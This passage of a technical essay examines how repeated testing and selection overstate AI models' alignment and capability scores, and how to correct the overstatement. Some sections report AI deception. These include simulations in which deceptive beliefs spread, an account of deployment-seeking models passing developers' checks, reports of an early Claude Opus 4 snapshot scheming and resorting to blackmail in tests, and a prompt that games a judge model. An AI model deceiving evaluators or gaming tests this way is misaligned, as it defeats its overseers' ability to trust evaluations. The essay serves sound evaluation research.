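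Retesting does more damage. If the test's errors are random and the developer gives every model up to ten attempts, nearly all the aligned models and 65% of the misaligned ones eventually pass. About 15% of the models that pass are then aligned, little better than the 10% that results from training on the test.

A second test can help considerably if its errors are independent of the first test's. With two independent tests, each 90% accurate, 90% of the models that pass both are aligned. If both tests make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 50%. Likewise, keeping a test out of training helps little if a test used in training has similar weaknesses. Anthropic keeps its alignment evaluations separate from training, which should make them more informative to the extent that their errors differ from those of the tests used in training.

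On balance, MacDermott's distinction holds. Rejecting candidates leaves the relationship between score and trait as it was in the original pool, while training can change it. But that relationship may already be weak, especially among the highest scorers.

### How much pressure selection applies

Researchers compare the strength of selection and training by measuring how far each shifts the distribution of results, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each result's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used.

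For the best of N independent candidates, the calculation is short. Let u be a candidate's position among all the candidates the developer could have drawn, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A random candidate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner is N × u^(N−1) times as likely to be at position u, because the other N − 1 candidates must all be below it. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winner's possible positions gives

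KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints therefore applies 2.05 nats of pressure, and choosing the best of 100 applies 3.62. These figures are upper bounds if candidates can be identical or tie, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains for a model's written answers. If a share p of candidates passes, a pass mark makes each of them 1/p times as likely to be chosen, so it applies log(1/p) nats. That is 1.84 nats for the mark 1 SD above the average and 3.78 for the mark 2 SDs above.

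Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if true values are normally distributed with SD σ, a selection pressure of K nats can raise the average true value by at most σ√(2K). In the honesty example, σ is 2 points, so choosing one of 20 checkpoints can gain at most 4.0 points. Choosing with a perfect test would gain 3.7 points, and choosing with the noisy one gains 2.1.

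The number of nats doesn't show whether the pressure selects for a better trait or for measurement error. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints applies 2.05 nats even if all 20 are equally honest and the top score came from luck.

### Selection and reinforcement learning on the same score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known comparison of the two methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the true values. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels.

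Gao and colleagues then pushed up the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores update the language model's weights. With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score was approximately

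best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then confirmed that it predicted results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Reinforcement learning needed far more nats than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues point out that training can change a model in ways unrelated to either score, which adds to the KL divergence without making the answers better or worse. The difference in nats therefore doesn't show that a nat of selection is more dangerous than a nat of training. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike. Reinforcement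 learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. In this experiment, selection was not clearly safer than training for a given rise in the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues also derive the rule that, when the error is normally distributed and independent of the true value, a fraction r of a measured lead is real. Under this rule, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. They attribute the fall they observed mainly to extremal Goodhart, because strong optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

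Aouad and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain depends on either the pressure in nats or roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so pressure beyond what the data can support adds no benefit and may do harm. The best gold score rose with the number of comparisons about as the theory predicts, both for best-of-n and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

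However, the idealized form is closer to selection than to ordinary training. It takes 8,192 answers that the original model has already written and gives more weight to those with high proxy scores. Real reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that this can make a behavior common even if the original model would almost never show it, while best-of-n can return only answers the original model produced. Wahi also warns against ranking methods only by their distance from the original model, because a small change can exploit an error that is already easy to reach.

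Selecting from a pool of checkpoints can pick out a test-aware model only if training has already produced one, whereas training on the test can create one. The difference is clearest when the scores are not used to design the next training run.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when a larger pool starts to do harm. They study problems with right and wrong answers, and assume that the scores of each group are normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, choosing the top scorer works at first and then fails as the pool grows. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

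n* = exp[(difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in SDs)²)]

For example, if right answers average 4 points more and the SDs are 3 and 4.5, n* is about 35. If they average 6 points more, n* is about 3,000. The formula is rough, especially for small pools, but it shows that the turning point depends heavily on quantities that a developer can rarely estimate well.

Yano and colleagues propose estimating n* from the scores alone. Their method splits the scores into two groups and assumes that the group with the higher average contains the right answers. That assumption would fail in the pool with test-aware checkpoints, where the less honest group scores higher.

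In all these experiments, researchers selected among answers, whereas a developer choosing a release selects among whole models. Answers are easy to generate, so researchers can compare thousands for one prompt, but few developers could compare thousands of finished models. Picking the best of 20 or 100 models applies much less selection pressure than the 10 nats in Gao and colleagues' largest test, so the decline they found under heavy pressure may never appear in a small pool of checkpoints. A small pool can still produce a bad winner if some candidates have a large persistent error.

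An example in Wahi comes closer to choosing between variants, because it concerns a prompt that would shape all later answers. In a production system for finding defects, an automatic change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favored, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A pass mark based on the judge's acceptance rate would have let the new variant through.

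## What happens when the same test decides round after round

Developers seldom use a test for just one choice. A team may score 20 variants, make 20 new variants from the best one, and score those on the same test. No training update uses the scores, but they still pass information about the test to the model by determining which variant the next round starts from and which changes to the recipe stay. Choosing one of 20 variants passes on at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. Training on the test could pass on far more, but the bits add up over the rounds, and later variants inherit whatever helped the selected ones score well.

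New variants inherit some of their parent's measurement error. In an earlier example, true levels of honesty had a variance of 4, persistent errors 4 and random errors 9. The highest-scoring of 20 variants from such a pool scores, on average, 7.7 points above the pool's mean, made up of 1.8 points of honesty, 1.8 of persistent error and 4.1 of luck. Suppose this winner becomes the parent of 20 new variants, which vary around it as much as the first 20 varied around their average. If the developer draws new questions for each round, the luck disappears, but the new variants inherit the honesty and the persistent error. After five rounds, the model is about 9 points more honest, but its score on new questions has risen by about 18. Half of the apparent progress is error, and retesting would not reveal it.

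If every round uses the same questions, the new variants also inherit some of their parents' luck. A variant that differs only slightly from its parent will give mostly the same answers, including those the parent got right by chance.

### The ratchet

A winner's luck causes a different problem when later candidates don't inherit it. In the running example, the average winner among 20 checkpoints scored 76.7, but its true level was 72.1. If the developer uses that score as the baseline for the next round, a new candidate that is exactly as honest as the winner, with its own random error (SD of 3), will beat the baseline only 6% of the time. A candidate that is 3 points more honest will beat it 30% of the time. The developer will therefore reject most real improvements of this size and may conclude that progress has stopped. Only a much better or even luckier candidate can replace the baseline,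 so the baseline can only rise.

Retesting the old winner alongside each new candidate, on new questions, removes this bias. An equally honest candidate then wins half the time, and one 3 points more honest wins 76% of the time.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effects of reusing a test in the most detail, in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They studied loops in which a language model improves its own instructions, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model reads its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small set of items, called the selection set, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. All 20 rounds use the same selection set.

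To see how much of the progress was real, Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items that the loop never used. Their main study used two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and three tasks: sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for, sorting bank customers' messages by purpose, and solving school mathematics problems. They recorded their hypotheses before the first run and repeated each setting with eight random seeds. The greedy loops ended with these averages, in percentage points:

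| Task and model | Selection score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | The same, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Questions, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Bank messages, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance for the bank messages. The bank messages were also the clearest case of the selection score showing progress that hadn't happened. With 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

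Other hypotheses held only in part or not at all. Hu and Tang expected a larger selection set to lead to better instructions. It did for sorting questions, but there was no detectable improvement for mathematics. An exploratory study had suggested that greedy loops with 16 items would leave the model worse at sorting bank messages than at the start. In the main study, the average loss was 0.6 points, within the margin of error, and only four of the eight runs lost accuracy.

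### Why stricter rules didn't help

Most of the proposed changes were bad, which is one reason to expect harm from a noisy loop. In a separate set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially when the task was sorting questions. After that, only 4–39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the average effect was a loss, ranging from 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger models' rewrites were not much better.

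If nearly all changes are slightly harmful, a model can get steadily worse while its test results show steady progress. Suppose each round tests four rewrites, each of which lowers accuracy by 1 point, and their measured gains have independent errors with an SD of 3 points. At least one rewrite will then look like an improvement in 84% of rounds. With a new selection set each round, the model would lose about 17 points over 20 rounds, even though every accepted change would have a positive measured gain.

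The obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. For a single decision on new items, with independent errors, the best rule accepts the top candidate if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, s is the SD of the true effects, and e is the SD of the error in the measured gain. In an earlier pilot, later rewrites of the small model's question-sorting instruction had a μ of −9.4 points and an s of 7.1. If a rewrite changes whether the model is right on about a tenth of the items, e is about 8 points with 16 items and 2 with 256. A rewrite should then need a measured gain of about 12 points with 16 items, but less than 1 with 256.

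Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules over whole runs, and none reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 items, a rule based on the pilot's estimates finished with held-out accuracy 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1). A rule that chose the best rewrite on half the items, then kept it only if it also won on the other half, finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance.

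The third rule, which accepted a change only if the gain was statistically significant, missed most of the available improvement at sorting questions. In eight runs with the small model and 16 items, it accepted only two changes, neither harmful, and accuracy rose by 6.3 points. The greedy rule accepted 22 changes, four of them harmful, but accuracy rose by 13.7 points.

A likely reason is that reusing a selection set already makes greedy acceptance stricter, through the ratchet. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. With 16 items, they found that changes accepted in the first round overstated their real gain by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the single-round formula predicts once it allows for acceptance. Changes accepted later had to beat an instruction that had itself won on the same items. These overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that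 the formula predicts for new items. Each accepted change still added to the error of the one before. The excess of the selection score over held-out accuracy, measured relative to its value for the starting instruction, averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten.

Whether lock-in blocks much real progress is less clear. In the runs where every rewrite had a held-out score, the share of rewrites that looked better on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten, while the share that did better on the held-out items fell only to 16%. But most of these late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the measurement error of the held-out set, so many may not have been real. Hu and Tang tried drawing a new selection set each round in one setting, with only three seeds, and it did not raise the final gain.

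### A small audit that the loop never sees

A much simpler measure did make the loops' reported gains more accurate. Hu and Tang audited the loop by scoring only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loop's reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. It required 128 extra evaluations, about a tenth of the number the loop had already used.

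An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in these runs, so the audit can show that a claimed gain of 20 points is mostly false, but not whether a gain of 3 points is real. Hu and Tang estimate that determining this would take a few hundred items.

The overstatement also appeared with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an already competent instruction. In the first four of these runs, the reported gains in loops with 16 items averaged 12.5 points on questions and 14.1 on bank messages, but accuracy on held-out items fell by 2.2 points on questions and did not change on bank messages.

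Hu and Tang then examined GEPA, a published program that searches for better prompts. With 16 validation items, it reported an improvement of 38.8 points on questions, but the real improvement was 19.2. On bank messages, it reported 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2.

GEPA's results also show why a developer might reasonably use a small test anyway. With a fixed budget of evaluations, GEPA could compare 91 prompts on 16 items but only 9 on 256 items. The real gain on questions was about the same either way (18.5 and 19.0 points), because the wider search made up for the noisier choices. However, the small test made the reported gain far too high.

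### A baseline that rejected eight changes in a row

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, encountered the ratchet by accident. They were improving a harness, the code and text that control a language model's prompts, tools and memory, while keeping the model's weights fixed. In each round, another language model proposed two edits to the harness. The researchers tested the system with each edit on 48 travel-planning tasks and used a set of rules to compare the result with the current baseline.

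In an early attempt with a model of 9 billion parameters, one lucky evaluation set the baseline too high, and the rules then rejected eight edits in a row. In an early attempt with another model, Tencent's hy3, the rules accepted four edits in ten rounds, but together those edits made the system worse.

Tian and colleagues responded by measuring the harness again after each accepted edit and using the new result as the baseline. The overstatement was clearest with a model of 4 billion parameters. Its three accepted edits scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 (where 1 is perfect) when accepted, but the same harnesses scored only 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again. In the later attempt with the 9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the three accepted edits averaged 0.378 both times. The formula predicts a small overstatement when each round chooses between only two candidates and averages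 four runs of each.

Measuring again on the same 48 tasks corrects for luck in the model's answers, but not for luck in the choice of tasks. Tian and colleagues therefore also used 72 tasks that had played no part in development. The smaller model's score rose by 0.133 on those tasks and by 0.143 on the original 48, so in this case hardly any of the final gain came from fitting the harness to particular tasks.

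Both papers selected instructions or harnesses for task accuracy, not model weights for traits such as honesty, so their figures may not carry over. A large behavioral audit, such as Anthropic's of 4,100 sessions, should have much less random error than a 16-item selection set. But answers to a mathematics problem are right or wrong, whereas trait tests usually depend on a judge model and a simulated user, which can add persistent error that a larger test won't remove.

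### A simulation of deceptive beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates how persistent errors of this kind spread. Each simulated model holds a fixed number of beliefs. Each belief has a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world, and an alignment signal, which is how much it helps the model on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative and its signal is positive.

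A simulated test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is the average signal of those beliefs. The chance that a model becomes a parent of the next generation is proportional to exp(β × F), where β sets the strength of selection, so models with higher scores get more copies. True value has no direct effect on this chance.

In the simplest version, value and signal are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, and the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

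1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

This is 25% if the signal is unrelated to true value and about 10% if the correlation is 0.8. The final share of deceptive beliefs in the simulation depended mainly on this correlation, ρ. It was 35% with no correlation and zero with a perfect correlation. The share stayed between 19% and 21% over the whole range of selection strengths, β, that Eicher tried. Stronger selection mostly brought the population to its final state sooner.

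A second version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have high value and a high signal, neutral beliefs are low on both, and deceptive beliefs have negative value but the same average signal as benign ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population on average. The test tends to remove neutral beliefs, but benign and deceptive beliefs can both spread because their signals are equal on average.

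The actual rise is smaller than the gap between these two figures, because they measure different things. The 10% is the share of beliefs that come from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% counts every belief with negative value and a positive signal. Some of those beliefs also come from the neutral cluster, so their starting share was above 10%. When half of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final figure was 55%. The strength of selection again had little effect.

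Without new beliefs, selection can only reshuffle the beliefs that the first generation had. Eicher therefore added mutation, which randomly swaps some of a model's beliefs for new ones, roughly as fine-tuning might. Under strong selection, the average test score reached 0.96 with mutation, compared with 0.70 without it. True value did not improve, and with mutation it was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

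Eicher also tried improving the test. Replacing questions as the population changed lowered the average true value. Gradually strengthening the correlation between signal and value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share by about 9 points and raised true value without lowering test scores.

The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not how common deceptive models are. Its beliefs are separate items with fixed values that add up, and the researcher chose how many were deceptive and how well they scored. Real developers also don't copy models in proportion to one test score. More generally, selection can spread a harmful feature that scores as well as a good one, even if nothing in the model is trying to deceive anyone.

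### Motives that survive a developer's checks

A model that did try to pass the test would add another problem. In developer iteration, developers train a model, inspect it, change the training and try again. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, has described this as a second stage of selection after reinforcement learning. In this account, a motive is a pattern inside the model that favors actions expected to bring about some result, and it gains influence if the behavior it causes leads training or developers to keep it.

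Training and inspection often favor different motives. The rewards in training are imperfect, so a model that cheats to get reward may do better than one that does what its developers intended. Developers can check for this, for instance by credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward will accept, and the developers will notice and can then reject that model or change its training. Repeating this process favors the motives that developers intended.

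Repeated selection on the same test can also favor a model that wants to be deployed, either as an end in itself or to gain the influence it needs for some other goal. Such a model has a reason to behave well under inspection and to turn down the offered reward.

Suppose that 10% of candidates have the intended motives, 1% aim to be deployed and 89% have other faults. A check passes 90% of the candidates with the intended motives, 90% of those that aim to be deployed and 10% of the rest. After three independent checks, about 90% of the remaining candidates have the intended motives, 9% aim to be deployed and 1% have other faults. The checks removed nearly all the candidates with other faults, but those with the intended motives still outnumber those that aim to be deployed by only ten to one, as they did at the start.

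Mallen acknowledges that this outcome may not occur. A model that wants to be deployed might fail to recognize an inspection or lack the skill to deceive the developers, or the developers might have tools that reveal its reasoning. Mallen also warns that repeatedly training against something close to the developers' own checks may give a model a new drive to behave well in tests. It may also make the model more aware that it is being tested, which Mallen thinks happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The account is a simplified model rather than a measurement, and Mallen notes that it omits influences such as an AI model's own reflection on its goals.

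### What a pass means after many snapshots

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to the process the card described. As nostalgebraist understood it, the company ran the same tests on many snapshots of a model and used the results to guide training. This implied that the company would keep training until a snapshot passed enough of the tests, then release that snapshot.

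Under such a rule, the released model always passes most of the tests, so passing is weaker evidence of how it behaves. The model might be well aligned, or it might have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the tests. It might also be a deceptive model that recognizes tests. Or it might just be the first snapshot that happened to pass these particular tests, while still tending to fail similar ones as the other snapshots do.

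Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Apollo did not test the released version, which Anthropic believed would have produced more reassuring results. But nostalgebraist pointed out that Anthropic would believe this after repeating its process until a snapshot looked aligned.

nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 really was a deceptive model of this kind. The complaint was that very little of this confidence came from the evidence in the system card, because a deceptive model might have produced much the same results.

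Two people who co-wrote Anthropic's alignment assessment replied in the same thread. One said the description did not fit this release well, because the team had mostly searched for new inputs that would make the model misbehave instead of running a fixed list of tests. The team had also recorded some bad behavior without trying hard to remove it, such as the model sometimes resorting to blackmail in test scenarios. The team didn't understand why the model did this, so it avoided training the model on similar scenarios, because that training might have fixed only those cases. The co-author also didn't think the team had iterated very hard against the assessment.

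These points weaken the complaint considerably for that release. Because the search looks for new inputs each time, a snapshot can't keep an advantage from one lucky list of questions. There was also less selection if the team mostly recorded problems rather than rejecting snapshots until one showed none. But any search misses some kinds of fault, and a model with only those faults will pass every time. The same co-author conceded that adaptive testing "only kicks your concern one level up", because a team could also iterate until its best search stopped finding problems.

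The other co-author argued that testing many snapshots can strengthen the evidence. A model learning to deceive would probably have made mistakes at some point in its development, so a clean history is more reassuring than one clean result at the end. This is a good answer to the worry about deception, as long as early snapshots are bad at hiding it and the developer takes their failures seriously. It doesn't address the worry that a snapshot passed by luck, while related snapshots may have failed openly. A developer should count any such failures as evidence about the released model.

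This co-author also described a different stopping rule. The team continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch, and it gave less weight to tests whose results it had used heavily in training. But it held no test back until the end, so the separation between tests used to guide training and tests used to decide when to stop depended on the team's judgment.

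Anthropic's staff also said that the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. They relied mainly on the argument that Claude Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. One of them agreed that the methods wouldn't be enough for future models that could hide their intentions. Other commenters were unsatisfied and argued that if the procedure is inadequate for current models, the company should explain how it will have a better one in time for more dangerous models.

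nostalgebraist suggested holding some tests back and running them only on the final snapshot, as a gate for release, much as Hu and Tang's audit used items that the loop had never seen. A gate has a difficulty that an audit does not. If the final snapshot fails, the developer will presumably try to fix it and run the test again, and the held-back test then starts to guide development too. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, the best a developer can do may be to consult such tests rarely. Only a result from the first use is free of selection on that test.

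## Correcting the winner's score and planning the comparison

A developer who has picked the best-scoring checkpoint can estimate its true level by testing it again. If the developer knows how noisy the existing scores are, those scores are enough to make the estimate.

### Shrinking scores towards the average

Shrinkage needs the candidates' scores and the test's reliability, r, for that pool. It replaces each score with

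pool average + r × (score − pool average)

This applies the earlier rule that, on average, only a fraction r of a measured lead is real. In the running example, it reduces the winner's lead from 6.7 points to 2.1, so the developer would report an honesty level of 72.1 instead of 76.7.

As with checkpoints C and D earlier, shrinkage can change which checkpoint is chosen when some scores are noisier than others, for example because the tests differ in length. Suppose true honesty scores have an SD of 2 points. One checkpoint scores 6 points above average on a short test with an error SD of 4, and another scores 4 points above average on a test about seven times as long, with an error SD of 1.5. Their expected true scores are 1.2 and 2.6 points above average, and the second checkpoint has about a 74% chance of being more honest than the first.

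The developer still has to estimate r. One method is to subtract the variance of the random error from the variance of the scores, which in the example gives 13 − 9 = 4 for the variance of the true levels. But the variance of 20 scores is very noisy. In about one such pool in six it will fall below 9, as if the checkpoints didn't differ at all, and in about one in eight it will exceed 18, which puts the estimate of r above 0.5. Results from earlier training runs of the same kind would make the estimate steadier.

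Shrinkage also assumes a shape for the distribution of true levels, usually a normal curve, and is only guaranteed to correct the winner's curse fully when that shape matches the real distribution. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) ran simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in American neighborhoods and found that shrinkage reduced the overstatement for the top neighborhoods but didn't eliminate it.

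A developer can also shrink scores towards a quicker measurement instead of the pool average. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tried this on models whose answers vary from sample to sample, shrinking towards each model's score when it always picked the most likely next word. With only one sampled answer per question, this made the rankings more stable. It helped on benchmarks where the quick ranking agreed with the one from many samples, and did harm where the two disagreed. The paper used only four benchmarks, but a developer who shrinks behavioral scores towards questionnaire scores would run the same risk.

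Averaging scores over neighboring checkpoints can also reduce noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) did this with several checkpoints of each run, which improved decisions based on model comparisons by an average of 2.4% across 30 tasks. Averaging reduces only the noise between one checkpoint and the next, and it would also blur a real change, such as a model starting to recognize tests partway through training.

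### Measuring the winner again

Retesting the winner on new items takes more work than shrinkage but doesn't depend on a statistical model of the pool. The new score, which would average 72.1 in the running example, is unbiased as long as the second test isn't used to choose the winner.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this method to check a selected trait rather than a selected model. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, a model trained on harmful medical advice had shifted most clearly on two, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those. One was self-interest, which covers whether a model declines resources or autonomy that its task doesn't require. The share of acceptable answers on this trait dropped by about 18 points in the preliminary run but by only 12 on the new questions. The first estimate was so rough (a 95%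 interval of about 7 to 30 points) that the difference could be chance, but a smaller second drop is what we would expect after selecting the traits with the clearest shifts.

Some developers already use one test to select a model and another to report its score. *CHART* (2026), which describes a way of training search agents, uses 50 questions to select checkpoints and a 150-question test for every number it reports.

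A developer can also screen many candidates briefly and retest a few at length. Suppose the budget allows twice as much testing in the running example. If all 20 checkpoints take a test twice as long, the winner has an average true lead of 2.6 points. If all 20 instead take the original test and the five top scorers then take a new test four times as long, choosing the winner on both tests together gives an average true lead of about 2.9 points. The total amount of testing is the same, but none of the extra testing goes to checkpoints that already look mediocre.

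However, the developer has now used the second test to help pick the winner, so the winner's score on it is about 1 point too high on average. If the five finalists were equally good and the developer chose by the second test alone, the score would be 1.7 points too high on average. To get an unbiased score, the developer needs a third set of items, given only to the winner after it has been chosen.

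A developer can easily make this mistake without noticing. They might retest the winner, find the result disappointing, and then retest the runner-up, which does better. Switching to the runner-up may well be right, but its retest score is now biased upward because the developer chose the higher of two scores.

### Estimating the overstatement by resampling

Without new items, a developer can still estimate the overstatement from the item-by-item results of the original test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for public leaderboards, which rank models by their average score over a set of tasks. They use a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating a test by drawing results at random from those already collected:

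1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each drawn task. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a test of 500 tasks.
2. Rank the models by their average score on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the model that comes first and subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and average the differences.
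5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because the smaller test is noisier than the real one, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

In the third step, the score on all the tasks stands in for the true level, and the score on the drawn tasks for a test result. The difference between them shows how much luck raised the winner's score. Keeping all the models' results on a task together preserves any tendency for the models to fail the same tasks. The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on.

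Drawing fewer than N tasks matters because noise in the full scores makes equally good models look different. A bootstrap that draws all N tasks treats too much of these gaps as real, so it underestimates how much luck raised the winner's score. With fewer tasks, each draw is noisier, and small false gaps have less effect on which model wins.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. The largest correction was on a benchmark with 50 tasks, and the smallest was on one with 988. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software problems, the correction lowered the two models tied for first place from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point drop.

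The same draws show how uncertain the ranking is. For each model, the researchers found the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of the draws, then grouped models whose ranges all share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the top group contained 13 of the 173 models. The group grew to 29 with 99% ranges and shrank to 4 when tasks from the same software project varied together, though this second change hardly affected the correction to the top score.

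To check the corrections, the researchers repeatedly split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The winner's average error over the 14 benchmarks fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. They also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true levels, and compared several methods. All figures are in points:

| Correction to the winner's score | Average overstatement left | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
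|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Bootstrap with all N tasks | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Repeatedly splitting the tasks in half | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |

Most of the methods removed most of the bias, but none reduced the typical error by as much as a quarter, so a corrected score can be right on average and still be far off for a single model.

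Shrinkage removed only 22% of the overstatement, probably because the models in the pool varied so much in quality that the test looked reliable overall, even though it could hardly separate the best ones. A developer should therefore estimate reliability from sibling checkpoints rather than from every model tested.

The bootstrap can also correct too much. When two models' true levels differ by 10 points on a 500-task test, selection overstates the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the bootstrap subtracts 0.18 points on average.

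These benchmarks measure skills rather than traits, although two of them use judge models. The procedure should also work on a table of scenarios and checkpoints from a behavioral audit, if the developer has kept the individual scores. A developer who has only summary figures can use McLatchie and Vehtari's estimate, based on k(N), as a quick substitute.

### Intervals for a selected winner

A developer may also want a range for the winner's true level. The usual 95% interval of about two error SDs either way is too optimistic because it doesn't account for how the winner was chosen.

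Andrews and colleagues derive estimates and intervals that account for selection. If errors are independent, selection requires only that the winner's score exceed the runner-up's, so the method finds the true level that would make the observed score typical of scores above the runner-up's. Suppose the winner scores 76.7, with an error SD of 3. If the runner-up scored 70, the estimate stays close to 76.7, because selection has little effect when the margin is that wide. If the runner-up scored 75.1, the estimate is 73.8. If the runner-up scored 76.5, the estimate falls to about 46, which is absurd in a pool that averages 70.

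Near ties are common among checkpoints, so this method needs a safeguard. One option is to make the intervals wide enough to cover all the candidates' true scores at once, then use the winner's interval. With 20 independent candidates, this widens the interval from ±5.9 points to ±9.0. Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid method that keeps the first method's good results for clear winners and limits the interval's width.

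Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, construct an interval that is wide when many candidates could plausibly have won and approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead. Their method doesn't require normal or independent errors. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a little randomness to the choice of winner. This gives shorter intervals than existing methods, and the chosen candidates are almost as good as those chosen without the added randomness.

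These methods take the choice of model as given. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's goal. A developer who wants an accurate figure for the released model may need a different correction from one who wants to minimize the loss from missing the best candidate.

### When the search itself used the test

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure, SIREN, for cases where the pool of candidates is itself the product of many rounds of testing and adjustment. The developer ends the search, freezes a shortlist and sets aside test items that the search never used. SIREN randomly splits those items in half, ten times in the paper's experiments. It uses one half of each split to weight the candidates, giving higher scorers more weight, and the other half to measure their weighted average score. The final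 estimate is the average across splits, with a margin of error calculated by bootstrap.

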